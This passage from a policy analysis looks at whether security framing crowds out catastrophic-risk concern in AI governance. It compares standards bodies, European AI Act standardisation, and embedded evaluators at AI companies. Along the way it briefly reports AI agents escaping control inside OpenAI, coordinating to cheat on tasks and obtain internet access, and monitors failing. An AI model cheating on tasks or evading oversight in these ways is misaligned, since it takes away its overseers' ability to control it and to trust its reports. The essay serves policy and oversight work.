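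Even so, the same people and organisations often use more than one framing. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back that ban. Sobel evidently did not think his human rights work made the superintelligence bill redundant.

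The Future of Life Institute did something similar. In March it sent NIST the filing on "synthetic insider threats". In September, after world leaders at the United Nations had urged restraint in the race to superintelligence, the Institute's executive director welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but wrote that the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The Institute for Security and Technology runs a ransomware task force and a nuclear weapons programme, and now also runs an initiative on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

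The British government is the best test because it put security into the name of its AI institute in February 2025, so if the name had pushed out concern about losing control, it should have done so there. On 29 November 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that no reliable evidence suggested current safety and security techniques would work on more capable systems. The name may still affect what staff feel able to say. The serving leaders wrote about missing methods and evidence, whereas Irving, after leaving, called for a pause in AI development and wrote about everyone dying.

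In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham describes AI that could build itself without human control as "a dangerous tipping point" and calls on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. The same statement covers a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, a review of every department's cyber defences, and a bill that would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The prime minister addressed both security and catastrophic risk on one afternoon, and the attack may have made it easier for him to talk about the larger danger.

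Security and misalignment work may compete for money later. The statement mentions £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Hospitals need protection now, and they will have many more advocates in Parliament than misalignment testing will. How the government divides the money will be better evidence of whether security crowds out catastrophic risk than what ministers say.

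### Backing for limits on development

A ban on superintelligence is the clearest example of a policy that depends on the catastrophic framing, and support for it grew while governments were adopting security language. ControlAI reports that more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones support its campaign, and that it has briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, is among the British supporters, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, has endorsed ControlAI's work. The figures are ControlAI's own, and supporting a statement about extinction risk is easier than voting for a ban, though the 70 who wrote to Burnham had asked for something more definite.

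In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently prohibit any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which such systems would need approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considers "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that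 the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development.

The open campaigns used the summer's security incidents as evidence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears of powerful systems escaping human control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI, called for prohibition now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a bestselling 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A post marking the book's anniversary, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), recounts how groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and get internet access. Much of that account rests on reports by the hacked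 company, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR. Without people whose job was to investigate and write up incidents, the campaigners would have had much less evidence.

The campaigners also have critics who reject their vocabulary but share some of their concern. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it like a person and obscures more important issues. Its headline also reports that increasingly concerned researchers want AI development to slow down.

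More support has not yet produced a limit on development. The British government told the 70 lawmakers that a ban was not the right approach. The American bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, putting him at odds even with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. All of this happened before the October guidance, so the guidance cannot have caused it.

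Burnham's statement is the best support for the worry that security language crowds out catastrophic risk. He described the danger almost as the campaigners do, then proposed four guardrails for an international agreement: AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. An official could justify nearly all of this in security terms. The prime minister took up the catastrophic framing but did not propose a halt, the policy that only that framing supports.

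That could be crowding out, with familiar security measures giving an alarmed prime minister something to offer instead of a ban. Burnham could equally have not proposed a ban because it is expensive, Britain cannot impose one on American or Chinese companies, and he also wants the economic benefits he mentions in the same statement. The guardrails are not trivial either, since a commitment that AI "does what we want" is a demand for alignment, in plain English, from a head of government.

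### Evidence from carbon taxes and reactors

Researchers have measured crowding out more directly in climate policy. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on support for a carbon tax, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support fell when they also offered participants a mild alternative, enrolling households in green electricity by default. The researchers thought the alternative gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they disclosed how little the default would achieve, support for the tax recovered, and people still liked the default.

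Agent security standards could easily have the same effect as the green default, since they are cheap and familiar and address part of the problem. The experiments measured people's opinions within a few minutes, which is very different from a legislature's choices over several years. But they suggest an easy precaution. Researchers who propose a containment measure should state in the same document how much of the danger would remain, for instance that the measure doesn't affect whether a model's aims are sound.

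Changing the frame can also have very little effect. In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found that reading about the benefits of climate policy for jobs, health or community, instead of the risks of climate change, made hardly any difference to Americans' willingness to support it. Teresa Myers and colleagues had found in 2012 that describing climate change as a threat to national security could anger people who already doubted it. Security language does not automatically win over sceptics, although Republican officials seem to have accepted it more readily than "safety".

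Concern can also survive a loss of attention. Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported in 2023 that early in the Covid pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but people did not become less worried about the climate. If the same holds for officials, a year dominated by cyberattacks might take misalignment off the meeting agenda without changing what they believe about it. Advocates could then put it back fairly quickly when an event gave them the chance.

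The history of American nuclear power supports the worry more than the climate studies do, though it also includes a case where a technical standard had the opposite effect. Baumgartner and Jones found that during the 1950s and 1960s the subject stayed with a small circle of experts, companies and one congressional committee, and that most press coverage was favourable. Critics broke up this circle by changing public views of nuclear power and taking their case to the courts, the states and other committees. One of their best opportunities was a dispute over a technical standard. In 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on its cooling criteria from January 1972 into 1973, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, used them to question government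 experts, some of whom turned out to share its doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974.

Congress had several other reasons, including the commission's conflicting duties to promote and regulate nuclear power. Still, the hearings gave critics a specific safety claim that the government's own experts would not defend under questioning, which a general warning about meltdowns could not have done. Misalignment tests could do the same. If a standard required companies to show that their containment holds, and they could not, campaigners for a pause would have better evidence than any they have now.

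The comparison is less encouraging for the two decades beforehand, when experts handled nuclear safety in private and few outsiders took an interest. Standards committees for AI agents could become similarly closed. Open dockets, published test results and campaigners who do not sit on the committees all reduce that risk.

### Whether standards work needed public alarm

The American work began without much public alarm, since CAISI's request and NIST's workshop both came before the public had heard of any escapes. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began escaping inside OpenAI in May, but the company did not give anything close to a full account until the end of July.

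The October guidance is harder to separate from the alarm, because the same events produced both. The agencies could have treated the escapes as a purely technical matter even if nobody had been talking about extinction, but somebody had to disclose the escapes first, and companies have reasons to keep such things quiet. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject much of the catastrophic case, think the safety community "deserves credit for keeping up pressure on companies". If that pressure made OpenAI or Anthropic more forthcoming, the campaigners contributed to the guidance, even though it never mentions their main concern.

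In Britain the link is more direct. In the same statement as Burnham's warning, the Prime Minister's Office said that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI before that presidency ends. Here officials are writing standards because a prime minister became alarmed, which is nearly the opposite of security language crowding out catastrophic risk.

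If the alarm fades, NIST's overlays and taxonomies would probably continue at their usual slow pace, because they are part of the agency's routine. The British standards could move much faster because they have a political deadline and the prime minister's support, but they could also stall if Burnham loses interest or office before other governments have agreed to anything.

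## Which bodies to work through, and what it costs

British officials have promised details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The European bodies that write standards for the EU AI Act needed more than three years to finish their first one. An alignment researcher who wants a standard to include a sentence about agents that nobody has attacked has to choose among venues that differ in speed, who may speak, whether anybody has to follow the result, and how many of the drafters work for companies it will apply to.

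### The venues compared

NIST is the easiest body to reach, and its staff can change a draft without a vote, but the comments on misalignment in early 2026 had little visible effect.

ISO develops AI standards in a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford University study by Roberts and Ziosi, reports that 45 countries take part in the committee and 25 more observe. A standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and the committee typically revises it after five years. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, came out in December 2023, so its next revision would normally fall around 2028.

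Europe has three official standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC work together on AI, and their members, like ISO's, are national standards bodies. ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, admits companies directly and gives larger ones more voting weight. ETSI can move quickly when a government has already written a draft. Britain published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI issued a technical specification based on it in April.

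| Venue | Dated example | Who decides | Legal force | What outsiders can see | Weight of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and partner agencies | Request on agent security, January 2026; control-incident guidance, October 2026 | Agency staff | None, until a contract or law cites the text | Requests, comments and final texts, free | No votes, but many of the comments |
| ISO/IEC | ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | National bodies, one vote each | None, until a law or contract cites the text | Mostly finished standards, for a fee | Multinationals can sit on several national committees |
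| CEN-CENELEC | Request for AI Act standards, May 2023; first standard, October 2026 | National bodies | Following the standard counts as obeying the law, once the Commission cites it | A draft at the public enquiry; working papers stay private | Over half of the committee members that one campaign group identified |
| ETSI | AI security specification, April 2025 | Members, including companies | Usually none, though the EU can ask it for standards with legal effect | Finished texts, free | Direct membership, with votes weighted by size |
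| OWASP | First list of threats to agents, February 2025; Top 10, December 2025 | Volunteer editors and reviewers | None | Finished texts, free | No company votes, but vendors' staff write and review |

The faster venues mostly produce non-binding text, at least at first. Open venues suit the strategy better because public drafts make dilution easier to catch. If NIST drops a sentence between a draft and the final version, anyone can compare the two and complain. In a closed committee, only a participant would notice.

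### What standards bodies can settle

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. They used fairness in language models as their example because it is complicated but fairly well studied. They concluded that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" questions at a high level and leave the "leading-edge" technical detail to faster organisations.

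Roberts and Ziosi compare AI with a shipping container. A factory can build and test a container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required strength. A standard for language models needs more detail, such as specific tests and benchmarks, and those go out of date before a committee can approve them. Committees also need consensus, which is hard to reach when the science is unsettled. Faster procedures exist, but they warn that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the resulting standards.

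The standards bodies also tend to turn disputed questions into technical ones. An ISO/IEC report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. A committee might similarly find it easiest to treat misalignment as a kind of unreliability.

Roberts and Ziosi rely on one case study, which they don't claim covers every part of AI governance, and they had to allow for interviewees with an interest in their own institutions. But tests for misalignment are less mature than tests for bias, so their argument probably applies more strongly to misalignment. That would make ISO a reasonable place for a definition that separates hijacked agents from misaligned ones, but a bad place for the test scenarios.

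Evaluators would have to write that layer, and a policy brief had already proposed a way to bring them in. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes had technical expertise, government backing and international contacts that few other bodies combined. It compared three arrangements:

- The governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, who are broadly like-minded, would agree on standards among themselves. This would be quick and expert but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. Safety thresholds for the most capable models would suit it.
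- The United States and China would agree on a baseline, perhaps with the Seoul group. Plans for responding to incidents would suit this arrangement.
- The institutes would work through the ISO/IEC committee, which is slow and less expert but has the broadest support. Shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would suit it.

Little of this has happened in the form the brief proposed. In 2025 Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and the standards bodies appeared weak, while two non-governmental groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, had formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committee. The American institute, now CAISI, has turned to industry-led standards. The British plan comes closest to reviving the proposal, since the AI Security Institute is to publish the details and the G20 includes both the United States and China. One of Burnham's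 proposed guardrails, prompt incident reporting, is close to the kind of standard the brief suggested those two countries might accept.

### The European standards for the AI Act

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requests to support a particular law. A standards body drafts it, and the Commission reviews the draft and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Because of this presumption of conformity, a paragraph in a European standard can matter more than the same paragraph anywhere else. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually the safest and cheapest.

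The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the board above the drafting committee had made two decisions to help it deliver the standards. The first standard, on quality management, still took until October 2026, and the rest remain in development.

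In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Most of those rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. A standards committee that cannot finish its work may therefore delay the rules it was meant to support.

Conventional security standards seem to take less time. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that standard to 18 November 2026, less than two years after the act, which covers the security of digital products, came into force. This is only one comparison, but it fits Roberts and Ziosi's argument, since security engineers had decades of settled practice to write down.

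European standards also have to be precise to gain legal effect, and Roberts and Ziosi think these bodies find precision hardest. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission lists the criteria its reviewers use. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and the text should cover the product, not the company's competence. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of technical detail. A test for misalignment would probably fail the reproducibility criterion until two laboratories could run it and get the same result.

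Importing an international standard does not always solve this. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support the AI Act's requirement on quality management, partly because the standard deals with risk to the organisation, while the act deals with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute held up work on quality management for over a year, according to *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. One expert on both committees told the group that nobody had challenged ISO's definition of risk until it came up in a regulatory setting.

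CEN takes about a third of its standards directly from ISO, so an ISO definition of loss of control would be the starting point in Europe even if the people who wrote it never considered regulation. Alignment researchers who care about the European text may need to read the ISO draft first.

As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It directs their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity. The final code, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, although Corporate Europe Observatory complained that AI companies had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. The clearest European wording on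 loss of control therefore came from outside the standards bodies, and it addresses the companies whose agents escaped in the summer.

### How the European committee reaches agreement

The standards work for the AI Act happens in a joint committee called JTC 21. Its experts draft texts in working groups, where they represent themselves, and try to reach consensus. National delegations then make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Before the final vote, a public enquiry lets any interested party comment.

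According to one participant in JTC 21, if the experts cannot agree on any method for verifying that a kind of system is safe enough, the standard contains no way for that system to comply. Disagreement then works against the company, rather than producing the weak standard that alignment researchers often expect. This is encouraging for anyone worried about misalignment, because there is no agreed method for verifying that a system is safe in that respect. But the same participant acknowledges that the act leaves companies other legal options, and many of them may assess their own high-risk systems.

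Other participants are less happy with how consensus forms. One told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A multinational can join several national bodies through its offices in different countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. An alignment organisation could do the same if it arrived with finished text.

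CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count them from LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23, and civil society for 13. Four people worked for Microsoft and four for IBM. The count was incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. Members who publicize their committee work may also differ from those who don't.

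The Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds a majority on the committee. It first acknowledged to the group that industry did, and called this a functional feature of technical standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both answers could be right, because independent consultants may be counted with industry or apart from it, and some groups may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. In the same reply, the Commission argued that expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies, whose knowledge it said the committee needs.

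Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. Many national AI committees have dozens of members, but an officer on one estimated that about twenty people there followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. Company staff are more likely to have time to do the writing.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited the standards bodies' code of conduct as a guarantee of transparency. But the same code forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who supplied information that is not in the official minutes. In April the European Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. The case record for the European Commission (2026) reply shows the Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration.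 Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had still asked the Commission for improvements.

The Commission has also proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. If it becomes law, evaluators might be able to supply test methods without spending years on a committee.

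### What it costs to take part

Organisations rarely publish how long a comment took them to write, so these figures are guesses. A short comment on one draft should take about a day. A filing like Anthropic's, which involved searching NIST's earlier publications, would plausibly take one or two weeks, including time for colleagues to approve it.

Published accounts give better information about committees. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described civil society experts struggling to find five hours a week for committee work. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that consolidating feedback while actively attending meetings was a full-time job. The table assumes 46 working weeks a year.

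| Task | Researcher hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short comment on one draft | About 8 | Guess: one working day |
| Full filing | 40 to 80 | Guess: one to two weeks |
| Part-time committee seat for two years | 460 | Five hours a week |
| Full-time committee seat for two years | 3,680 | Forty hours a week |

A part-time seat therefore takes about as much time as six to eleven full filings. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which would use up 345 of the 460 hours and leave 115 for effective work. One non-profit expert on the European side waited nine months to get access to documents. Members usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Two years would not have been enough to see the first AI Act standard from request to publication.

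The interviewee who mentioned five hours also said that some company-funded experts spend 80 hours a week on standards. That is probably an exaggeration, or at least an extreme case, but even a normal 40-hour week would be eight times as long.

Dedicated staff would work better than asking more researchers to give a few hours each. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members who came and went slowed the work down, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. Somebody who stays can learn the procedure once, join the handful who write the text, and know when a particular paragraph is open to changes. That person need not be an alignment researcher. Several organisations could share one standards specialist, who would bring a researcher to a single meeting or send researchers two pages for comment. If each request took a researcher three hours, 20 requests would take only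 60 hours.

Under this arrangement, a specialist may agree to a change of wording without seeing that it defeats the definition's purpose. The specialist should therefore send back every revised definition, however small the edit looks.

European trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small firms already do something similar. The EU funds an organisation to represent each of them in standards work. These organisations can take part in JTC 21 but have no vote. Their yearly grants range from an average of €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for the small-business group. The grants cover far more than AI, but they suggest that steady representation costs more than one salary.

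Researchers could instead use those 460 hours to design and check a set of evaluation scenarios, and evaluation results have a good record of getting officials' attention. Legislation is quicker to influence when a deadline is near. The Pentagon's assessment method, due in June 2027, may offer more to a researcher who studies scheming than two years on an ISO committee. Public campaigning can reach ministers directly, but a researcher who is good at building tests may lack the skills for it. For most researchers, the choice is mainly between evaluations and committee work, which is another reason to give the committee work to somebody else.

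### Assessors inside the companies

A small number of evaluators now have access that no standards body could offer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will work inside the company within agreed limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

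These agreements could influence standards indirectly. Embedded staff may see near-misses that a company would never report voluntarily, and they could publish estimates of how often monitors fail. NIST, NSA and CISA need this kind of evidence for their planned severity scale. An evaluator who has seen real incidents would also write a better definition than a committee working from news reports.

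Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position sound a little stronger than it is, because METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing. Bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't end their access.

The agreements also strengthen the complaint, reported by Johnson, that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small non-profits. The critics object that these groups both test models and help respond to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Security firms could take over incident response while the non-profits kept testing for misalignment.

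Reliance on a few organisations is also a problem for the standards strategy. METR appears in both companies' agreements, and Apollo Research, which filed a comment with CAISI in March, is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If METR's six people work full time at Anthropic, they spend about 11,000 hours a year there, enough for 24 part-time committee seats over two years. It would be hard to argue that they should sit on the committees instead.
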